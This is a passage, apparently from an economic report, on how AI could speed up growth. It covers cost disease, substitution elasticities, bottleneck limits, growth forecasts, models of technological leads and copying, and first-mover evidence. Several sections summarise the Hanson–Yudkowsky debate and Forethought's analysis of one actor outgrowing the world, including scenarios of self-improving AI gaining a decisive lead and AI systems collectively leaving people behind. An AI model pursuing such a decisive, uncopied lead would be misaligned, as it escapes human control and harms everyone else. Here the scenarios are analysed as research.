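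### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens to the slow sector when σ is low, which economists now call Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs or too few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with factory goods. Teaching, nursing and haircuts also get more expensive for this reason. If people keep buying these services, a growing share of income goes to the sectors that improve slowly, and total growth falls towards the growth rate of those sectors.

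Computers have followed the pattern since 2000. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of US business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously as the share fell, but its price dropped faster than firms increased their use of it.

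The cost disease, in which spending shifts towards slow sectors, explains little of the overall US slowdown. Foerster and colleagues divided the private economy into 15 sectors and found that growth fell from an average of 4.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1965 to 1.7 percent between 2000 and 2016. When they recalculated growth with each sector's share fixed at its average, the result was virtually the same. So growth fell mainly because the sectors themselves slowed down, though the comparison doesn't capture shifts within these broad sectors.

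More than two-thirds of the long decline in productivity growth came from changes specific to particular sectors. Construction accounted for about a third of the fall in trend GDP growth, and professional services and nondurable goods together accounted for another quarter.

Construction had such a large effect because other sectors use what it builds. Hulten's weights hold the stock of buildings and machines fixed, but when these become cheaper to make, every sector can afford more of them. Foerster and colleagues estimate that construction and durable goods, which include computers, together produce about 80 percent of the capital used in almost every industry. When the extra investment is included, a change in either sector's growth affects GDP growth almost three times as much as the sector's share of GDP implies. If one of these sectors made up 10 percent of GDP, an extra percentage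 point of productivity growth there would eventually add about 0.3 points to GDP growth instead of 0.1.

This makes a fast-improving producer of machines more important than its size suggests. But the model sets σ to 1, so a sector keeps its weight however cheap its products become. This overstates the weight of computers since 2000.

### The limit that bottlenecks set

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes. For a very large one, take the extreme case in which a sector becomes infinitely productive. Let X be that sector's output and Z the output of everything else. With a constant elasticity of substitution, total output Y follows

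Y^ρ = aX^ρ + bZ^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a and b are constants. In competitive markets, the first sector's share of spending is s = aX^ρ/Y^ρ, and the share of everything else is 1 − s = bZ^ρ/Y^ρ.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As X grows without limit, aX^ρ shrinks to zero and only bZ^ρ is left, which equals (1 − s)Y^ρ. Total output therefore rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With s = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the factor is 0.8⁻¹, or 1.25, so output rises by 25 percent when a fifth of what people pay for becomes unlimited and free. The two-stage model of AI training follows the same formula with s and σ both equal to 0.5, so the unimproved stage capped the gain at a factor of two.

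| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× | no limit |
| 20% | 1.10× | 1.25× | 1.95× | no limit |
| 33% | 1.19× | 1.50× | 3.4× | no limit |
| 95% | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× | no limit |

When σ = 1, output takes the Cobb-Douglas form, in which Y is proportional to X^s Z^(1−s). With s = 0.2, multiplying X by a hundred raises total output 2.5-fold, and multiplying X by a million raises it 16-fold. Each doubling of X raises output by 15 percent, so output has no ceiling, but it grows much less than X does.

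If σ is 2, the same two improvements raise output about eightfold and 40,000-fold. The fast sector's share of spending rises from 20 percent to 71 percent with the first improvement and to over 99 percent with the second. People can do without the slow sector's products, so it can't limit the economy's growth.

The low thresholds for explosive growth in the model of Davidson and colleagues depend on setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 1. Jones and Tonetti think σ is well below that. They cite an analysis of many earlier estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Firms can also replace workers by automating new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks are, so Jones and Tonetti use the lowest estimate, 0.3, for tasks. They also cite the falling share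 of income that goes to computers as evidence that σ is low.

These are reasonable grounds for a σ below 1, but the gains from automation differ greatly across a range from 0.3 to 0.7. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and infinitely productive software would add only 1 or 2 percent to output at the lower values in the table. All work that can be done at a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would add 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti print 18), 50 percent at 0.5 and more than 200 percent at 0.75. Conversable Economist describes the 19 percent as the gain from automating half of all economic inputs, but it is the gain from automating work that earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. Automating half of all inputs would add 35 percent at the same σ.

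The calculation also holds output in the remaining tasks fixed, which assumes that people whose work AI has taken over produce nothing else. If they moved into the remaining tasks and did them equally well, inputs there would rise by half, and the 19 percent gain would become 78 percent. If machines took over 95 percent of all work and everyone moved into the last 5 percent, output would rise about 72-fold at σ = 0.3, compared with 3.6-fold if nobody moved. Many office workers couldn't easily become electricians or nurses, so the actual gain is presumably somewhere in between. How fast workers can change jobs may matter as much as the exact value of σ.

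### Steady growth while automation continues

The limit applies when the set of automated tasks is fixed, but firms have kept automating new tasks for two centuries. In 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones showed how this can produce steady growth even though σ is below 1. In their model, machines become plentiful in the tasks they can do, so output depends on the tasks that people still do. When machines take over half of those tasks, the same people have twice as much time for each of the rest.

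If machines take over x percent of the remaining tasks each year, income per person eventually grows by

x/(1 − σ)

percent a year. With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.4, growth is 2 percent. It stays there even as the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, provided that machines take over the same percentage of what is left every year.

Two opposing effects keep the weights in balance. Automation gives machines more tasks, which raises capital's share of income, but the tasks machines already do get cheaper, which lowers that share, as in the cost disease. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent.

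They also estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, these improvements would have been confined to a fixed set of tasks and run into the bottleneck limit, and at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also preliminary.

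To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation helps produce ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. If automation continues at the pace of US business as a whole, growth in income per person accelerates, but only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with constant growth. Whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97 percent of them makes almost no difference for the first 75 years.

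If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would start at 4.2 percent, pass 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040. Income would become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This scenario requires the economy to be growing at 4.2 percent already, which is about twice the actual rate.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), Jones considers both rapid acceleration and business as usual possible over the next 25 to 30 years, and expects something in between. Growth could exceed 5 percent a year, but only after AI has automated nearly all the weak links. He also suggests that sustaining 2 percent growth may have required electricity, semiconductors and the internet, because older technologies were running out of improvements. If AI is only the next such technology,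 it could transform the economy but only keep growth from falling below 2 percent.

Anthropic approached Jones about a job when the article was in proof, and he has been a paid employee there since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford.

### The race between automation and bottlenecks

The formula for steady growth gives an idea of how fast AI would have to take over new tasks to offset the bottlenecks, as Davidson and colleagues think it could. With σ at 0.3 and people getting no better at the tasks they keep:

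| Growth in income per person | Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Time to automate half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 5% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 10% | 7% | 10 years |
| 30% | 21% | 3 years |

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation starts at a rate of 1.7 percent a year for business as a whole and 4 percent for the computer industry. Growth of 10 percent would therefore require automation about four times as fast as the economy-wide rate and nearly twice as fast as the computer industry's. For growth to keep accelerating, the automation rate would have to keep rising.

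AI might achieve this in work that people do at a computer, because one model can learn many jobs and developers can copy it immediately. It would be harder in construction or care, where robots would have to become good and cheap enough, factories would have to build them, and customers and regulators would have to accept them. The last tasks left are also likely to be the hardest, since firms automate the easier ones first.

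Growth could be fast for a long time even with a few permanent bottlenecks. If only people could ever do 5 percent of tasks, and workers could move into them, output would rise 72-fold, enough for 45 years of growth at 10 percent a year. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine arguments against explosive growth, including bottlenecks in production and regulation, and judged most unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

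Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about how far growth will be constrained. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than in even their fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

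### Forecasts of growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue that AI is extremely unlikely to produce double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is under way. They argue against forecasts by several people in AI, including Anthropic head Dario Amodei, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*.

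| Forecast or scenario | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, automation at its past pace | 2.5% | 2075 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | next 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | nearly 10% | 2040 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | no date given |
| Aschenbrenner | possibly 30% or more | decade after 2024 |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% | by 2040 |
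| Douglas | doublings of the economy, or 100% if yearly | 2030s |

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, while growth of 16.6 percent a year multiplies it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. A forecast that AI will make people twice as rich by 2041 therefore implies growth of less than 5 percent a year.

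Levels also let us compare their baseline with the bottleneck limit. After 15 years of 4.7 percent growth, income is 48 percent higher than it would be at 2 percent, which is about as much as free and unlimited computer work would add at σ = 0.5 if nobody changed jobs. So the baseline already assumes a very large effect. After 15 years at 10 percent, income would be about three times as high as at 2 percent. That would require a higher σ, a lot of physical automation, or workers who change jobs easily.

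According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, even though many want human contact or physically scarce goods such as land. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI has to make technology advance explosively.

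The second assumption concerns the cost disease, and the evidence on computers supports their doubts about it. The last assumption may be stricter than necessary. As an earlier example showed, machines that build more machines could raise output by 10 percent a year without any new technology. But that would require robots to take over physical work, so the first assumption would still have to hold.

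Moll and Imas have also bet that US income per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Winning would be only weak evidence for their baseline, because they would also win with growth of 12 percent.

Most economists expect less than Moll and Imas's baseline. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2.0 percent typical of official and private medium-term forecasts.

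The survey also asked economists to forecast growth in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, they gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for 2050 under the scenario was 3.5 percent growth, below the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas offer as a reasonable baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives an 80 percent range of 1.0 to 7.0 percent for this forecast. The economists' reasons for expecting modest growth included slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Several doubted that a rich economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

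The survey by Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run growth forecasts differed mostly because the experts disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had instead argued in 2025 that the main cause of disagreement about growth was disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The survey's result means that better measurements of AI capability are unlikely to settle the argument, while evidence on σ, adoption and job changes could. The survey ended in February 2026, so it doesn't reflect later AI progress.

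### What GDP can miss

Suppose a million people a year each pay a lawyer $100 for advice, then switch to an AI system that gives equally good advice for $1. If statisticians treat the AI's advice as the same service, they record unchanged output at a much lower price, and anything the lawyers do instead counts as growth. If they treat it as a new product, they record $100 million less in legal advice and $1 million more in AI services, so measured output falls even though everyone gets the same advice for less. If the system is free, the advice may not appear in GDP at all.

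Some benefits aren't part of output. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's largest effect could be on health, if it helps researchers treat cancer, heart disease or dementia. GDP includes what people spend on treatment, but not the value to them of living longer.

The boom in AI investment can make official statistics both overstate and understate AI's contribution to the economy. The IMF (2026) says that GDP includes the huge spending on data centres straight away, which exaggerates AI's immediate contribution. But companies often record the cost of training models and refining data as everyday expenses instead of investment, so the statistics leave out part of what they have built. The statistics also leave out productivity gains that spread to other firms. The IMF says similar problems hid productivity gains in the early years of information technology.

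Measurement problems can hide a speed-up in growth only if they get worse. Foerster and colleagues cite research finding that mismeasured computers and software did not explain the productivity slowdown before the 2008 recession. Another study they cite found that statistics understate growth when new products replace old ones, but by a roughly constant amount. AI could widen this gap, particularly if it replaces many paid services with free ones. Growth of 10 percent a year would still be hard to miss, because much of it would have to be in things that statisticians count fairly well, such as houses, energy and vehicles.

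## What a head start is worth under different kinds of growth

If AI speeds up growth, companies and countries won't all speed up at the same time. A developer six months behind lacks whatever the leader gained in the last six months, so the value of a head start depends on how fast the leader is growing and whether that rate is rising.

Suppose a follower reaches each level a fixed time L after the leader. When the leader's level is A(t), the follower's is A(t − L), and the ratio of their levels is A(t)/A(t − L). The delay stays fixed if both sides obey the same equation, dA/dt = f(A), and neither learns from the other, because the follower then repeats what the leader did from the same level.

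### How the ratio changes

Under linear growth, the follower stays a fixed number of units behind, so the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's tends to 1 as both rise. The ratio also tends to 1 near the top of an S-curve, because the leader has almost stopped growing and the follower is approaching the same ceiling.

Under exponential growth, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's stays constant at 2^(L/D), where L is the follower's lag and D is the doubling time. If the leader's level doubles every four months, a follower six months behind is one and a half doublings behind, so the leader's level is 2.8 times the follower's. In that case, when the leader's best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, the follower's has one of about 5.7 hours.

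Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio is

(1 + L/u)^(1/(p − 1)),

where u is the time left before the leader's singularity date. As u shrinks, the ratio grows without limit. With a growth exponent p of 1.5 and a lag of six months, it is only 1.4 three years before that date. It reaches 4 at six months before and 36 at about five weeks before, though the follower is still just six months behind.

The table gives the leader's percentage advantage over a follower one year behind. It uses the four example curves from the first section, which all rise from 100 to 110 in the first year.

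| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 7% | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| 10 | 5% | 6% | 10% | 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 1% | 10% | formula no longer applies |

A lead can widen without a singularity if the growth rate keeps rising. On the double-exponential curve that goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million in equal steps of time, a follower one step behind trails by a factor of 10, then 100, then 10,000. Ord counts this widening among the dangers of self-improving AI because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

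If a minimum generation time ends the acceleration, the ratio stops rising but stays high until the leader nears a ceiling. In the earlier example, where each generation of AI is 20 percent better than the last, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 10 percent better while a generation takes a year to produce. Once generations take a month, the same lead spans six generations and makes the leader's AI three times as good.

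### Adding copying

Followers also learn from leaders. Let G be the logarithm of the ratio between their levels, and suppose that copying closes this gap at a rate of c per year. If g₁ is the growth rate that the leader's own research produces and g₂ is the follower's, then

dG/dt = g₁ − g₂ − cG.

The gap settles where copying offsets the difference in growth rates, at G = (g₁ − g₂)/c. Suppose the leader's own growth rate is 0.6 in logarithmic terms (82 percent a year) and the follower's is 0.3 (35 percent a year). Without copying, two sides that start level are a factor of 20 apart after ten years. With c = 0.5, the ratio levels off at about 1.8. At that point the follower is growing as fast as the leader, and half of its growth comes from copying.

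If the leader grows at a constant rate, a follower that does no research of its own settles 1/c years behind, whatever that rate is. With c = 2, the lag is six months. But a faster leader grows more in those six months. If the leader's doubling time falls from four months to two, the settled ratio of leader to follower rises from 2.8 to 8, and if it falls to one month, the ratio rises to 64. To keep the ratio at 2.8, c would have to rise to 4 for a two-month doubling time and to 8 for a one-month doubling time.

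If the leader's growth keeps accelerating while c stays the same, the gap eventually widens, even if the follower's own research accelerates too. The next table returns to the case with p = 1.5 and shows the ratio between the two levels. The follower starts six months behind, grows according to the same equation and also copies the leader.

| Time before the leader's singularity date | No copying | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
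|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.06 |
| 6 months | 4 | 1.6 | 1.01 |
| 5 weeks | 36 | 4.1 | 1.03 |

Copying narrows the gap at first, but the gap widens again as the leader's growth accelerates. When the gap, G, is small, the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's by G/u, where u is the time left before the singularity date, while copying closes the gap at the rate cG. The gap therefore widens once u is less than 1/c. That happens about two years before the singularity date if c is 0.5, but only six months before it if c is 2. With the faster copying, the gap is still just 3 percent five weeks before the date, when the formula may no longer apply.

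So a leader can build a runaway lead only if it grows quickly compared with the rate at which others can copy it. A long head start isn't enough, and neither is a growth model that predicts a singularity.

### What makes copying faster or slower

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the 2008 blog posts in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about such leads. Hanson is the economist who described past growth as a series of exponential phases, and Yudkowsky is an AI theorist. One of Hanson's posts lists factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and several of these factors affect c.

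Publication raises c because rivals can read how a method works, and even a small disclosure can help them. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason step by step, with a graph of how its performance improved when it used more computing power to answer. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Shared standards make any leak more useful because a trick from one system is more likely to work in another.

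Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. A commenter in *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, expects leaks and spying to decline sharply once AI systems do the research, because no people will know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo.

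Rivals could still learn from the product itself. Customers can train their own models on an AI system's answers or take apart a chip or a robot. A leader that refuses to sell slows its rivals but gives up revenue that could pay for research.

Secrecy lowers c, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's report on its research, but Forethought thinks spies and hackers are hard to stop. Scarce equipment can hold followers back even when they know exactly what to do. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country without them can't make those chips even with a blueprint. Export controls on AI chips work the same way.

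Hanson also listed shared ownership and demand. If competitors own large stakes in one another, each loses less when another wins, so they have less reason to keep secrets. Demand matters because a ratio of levels doesn't translate directly into profit. A developer that is 5 percent better may win the whole market if all buyers want the best product, but a much larger technical lead may bring in little if most buyers are satisfied with something cheaper.

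### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky agreed that the factors on Hanson's list mattered. The two disagreed about what would happen when an AI system could improve itself.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood long before others how computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, his team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

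Hanson expected AI to develop in a similar way. If systems improve mainly by accumulating knowledge and small components, and developers follow common standards, most improvements can spread by trade or imitation. AI as a whole might then grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Hanson thought that even twenty brilliant insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, making it about a million times more effective, would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

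Hanson found some support in history. The ancestors of present-day life seem to have eliminated every other form of life, but late adopters of farming and industry fared far better. He attributed the difference mainly to information becoming much easier to pick up from others.

Yudkowsky thought a self-improving system's gains would not spread to other systems, even if its developers were willing to share them. Two AI systems with different designs would store what they had learned in incompatible forms, and code changes made for one would not work in the other. Each improvement would therefore mainly help the system that made it, including by helping it find the next improvement. In the copying model, this means accelerating growth with c close to zero.

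A very short lead could then be decisive. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a state is one day ahead of its rivals in running simulated human researchers on computers. If advanced nanotechnology already exists, the researchers might speed themselves up to 100,000 times human speed within an hour. At that speed, they would do more than 270 years of work in a day.

Yudkowsky described three forms the competition could take. If progress is smooth enough, no developer dominates, even if developers don't share their technology. If progress is steeper, a developer that keeps its technology to itself pulls ahead through compound growth, but sharing would prevent this. There might also be cliffs, where a single discovery lets one developer take over even if everyone had shared everything until then. A cliff is a sudden jump in the leader's level, so large that the leader can act on it before anyone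 copies it. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably a case of steep progress and that AI had cliffs.

Hanson replied that any technology can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way, so Yudkowsky needed separate evidence that AI was different. He also doubted that a project could stay hidden. Yudkowsky had said his argument would hold even if the takeoff lasted two years, but Hanson pointed out that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years may be hard but is not unheard of.

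Yudkowsky's separate point about people is harder to dismiss. Even if AI systems traded improvements freely, nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. AI systems as a group could therefore leave people behind even if no AI developer got far ahead of the others. Hanson expected people to keep a share of the gains, because AI systems would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves and would be reluctant to undermine those rights.

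### Who predicted better

Later developments have contradicted both. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, but large language models have far surpassed it by learning from text. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks, on which those models are based. He also suspected that a medium-sized computer cluster with the right design could do high-grade thinking much faster than people, but progress has required enormous computing power.

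Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. He argued that a system good enough to replace a person in one demanding job could also learn many others, and single models now write code, prove theorems and translate. Hanson was closer on how progress would spread. Many companies build similar models, reuse published methods and train new models on the output of older ones. According to Forethought, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving training techniques from US companies.

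The evidence is mixed on whether developers can directly trade the knowledge in their models. They can connect a language model to one that processes images, and can sometimes average the parameters of two models, particularly if both started from the same base model. But they can't easily transfer knowledge from one independently trained language model to another, except by training the second on the first one's output.

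One detailed review of the debate, written about fifteen years later, put Hanson slightly ahead, though some readers who replied to it thought Yudkowsky had done better. Hanson has so far been closer to right on the narrower question of whether gains stay with one developer. But that evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, so we can infer little from it about a system that improves itself faster than anyone can copy it.

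### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would complete a doubling within four years before it first doubled within one year. Even a four-year doubling would be much faster than recent growth, which took about two decades to double world output.

His main argument is that many developers will be trying to build useful AI. Before anyone builds a system with an overwhelming effect, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. The leader would then face rivals that had powerful AI, in a world that AI had already changed.

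The usual objection is that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build civilisations, so a small improvement in AI might also make an enormous difference. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers work directly on making their systems useful and would probably find the intermediate steps. This reply is convincing for abilities that developers already measure and sell, but less convincing for an ability that nobody is looking for.

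A gradual takeoff makes it less likely that an obscure project suddenly becomes dominant, but leads can still become large. A country with a six-month lead has 9 percent more output than its follower if output doubles in four years, and 41 percent more if it doubles in one year.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Forethought considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output through growth alone. The argument starts from the prediction that growth will accelerate once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. If growth stayed exponential at similar rates everywhere, countries' shares of world output would stay roughly the same.

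Suppose two economies produce 60 and 40 percent of world output, don't trade or copy, and follow the same hyperbolic equation with p = 2. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown 2.5-fold, and the larger economy's share is 86 percent. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller still hasn't quite tripled, and the larger economy's share is 98 percent.

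The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. One country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would be about 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

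No country can make everything it needs, though, and chips are the clearest example. Forethought accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere by two-thirds. But a country that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would recover soon if its economy doubled at least once a year. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to negotiate favourable terms.

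Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Poorer countries such as Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt existing technology. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its companies from selling AI services and advanced machines abroad, even though those sales would make the country richer.

The location of factories makes this harder still. US companies might control the best AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. A German manufacturer could pay for AI advice on how to build robots, then use those robots in Germany to build more. If several AI companies competed for its business, the manufacturer might keep most of the gains.

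Forethought also considers whether fear of setting a precedent would stop a group of countries from trying to outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Countries that foresee this may prefer not to start. Forethought doubts that this fear would stop allies with a strong common ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent a breakaway.

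Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. In the most likely version, a US-led group of countries outgrows authoritarian states by extending today's controls on chip exports. This analysis covers only economics, but the countries falling behind might use force before the gap became too large.

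A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires machines and buildings worth 1 trillion dollars, while the rest of the world has about 400 trillion dollars' worth. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its stock every month. Forethought estimates that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reaches human level. At that rate, overtaking would take almost nine years even if nobody else grew. Forethought adds in a later note that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has first improved explosively.

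Even a country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead. Once it approached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and the others would catch up, as followers do at the top of any S-curve. It could avoid this by using its lead to claim more resources, so that its output could level off higher than theirs. Forethought's main example is solar energy in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country claimed this energy in proportion to its economic output, a country with 90 percent of world output could make that share permanent, but one with 60 percent would get no further ahead. Forethought leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take more than a proportional share.

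## How long leaders have stayed ahead: firms, countries, arms races and AI

Technological leads have lasted anywhere from a few weeks to several centuries. Companies that start a new market often lose first place within about five years, and the superpowers usually matched each other's new weapons in less than five. But the gap between the first industrial countries and much of the rest of the world has lasted two hundred years, even though the technology behind it was never secret for long.

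### Firms that were first

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long the first seller of a new product had the US market to itself. For 46 major product innovations, the average wait for a competitor fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first seller's cost advantage, and some of it to growing markets. A handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), likewise concludes that imitations and substitutes seem to arrive sooner than they used to.

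Competitors still have to do a lot of work to catch up. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981, which covered 48 new products from US makers of chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, legally imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing the original, and took about 70 percent as long. For 14 of the products, which nobody had imitated yet, these figures are the innovating firm's own estimates.

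Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as innovation. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had made similar products and gained know-how that rivals lacked and patents didn't reveal.

Patents gave less protection than people often assume. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent, and by about 30 percent for prescription drugs. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products easier to copy, because the innovator would have had to publish information it was keeping secret.

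In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Suppose a firm takes five years to develop a product, and imitating it takes 70 percent as long. A rival that starts when the product goes on sale will be three and a half years behind. A rival that hears about the project after 18 months and immediately starts its own will be only 18 months behind, even if it learns nothing more and also needs five years. If development took six months, the rival that waited for the launch would be about four months behind, so a lead can be short simply because development is quick.

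Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* compared 50 Japanese firms with 75 American ones in 1985. The Japanese firms estimated that they developed and introduced new products and processes about 18 percent faster than the American firms, which put the difference at 6 percent. The advantage seemed to exist only for innovations based on technology from outside the firm, which suggests that the Japanese firms were quicker to imitate but not to invent.

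Many firms that create a market don't dominate it for long. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used old articles and books to identify the first seller of each of 50 kinds of product. Earlier studies had mostly surveyed surviving companies, and in one widely used database 52 percent of firms called themselves pioneers. Hindsight can also mislead, as with Howard Johnson's, which magazines in the 1960s praised as the pioneer of restaurant franchising, though many people would now expect that to be McDonald's.

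For 36 of the product categories, Golder and Tellis could compare the pioneer with the "early leader", the firm that sold the most when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneer | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Left the market | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years, and the typical pioneer led for only five years. Ampex sold the first video recorders in 1963, for example, but the market leader at the time of the study had entered in 1977. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to their willingness to spend heavily on building a mass market.

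*Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* found that studies were much more likely to report an advantage if they measured market share instead of profit or survival. Golder and Tellis measured market share and still found little lasting advantage, which makes their result more convincing. They thought that leaving out failed firms explained about half of the difference between their figures and earlier ones, but the meta-analysis found little evidence that this distorts results. Market share also doesn't measure the good profits a pioneer may have made before losing the lead.

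Some firms have stayed ahead for decades. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983, including Campbell's soup, Gillette razors and Wrigley chewing gum. Golder and Tellis point out that these brands came from a list of unusually stable markets, and that few of them had been the first to sell their product.

### Britain and its followers

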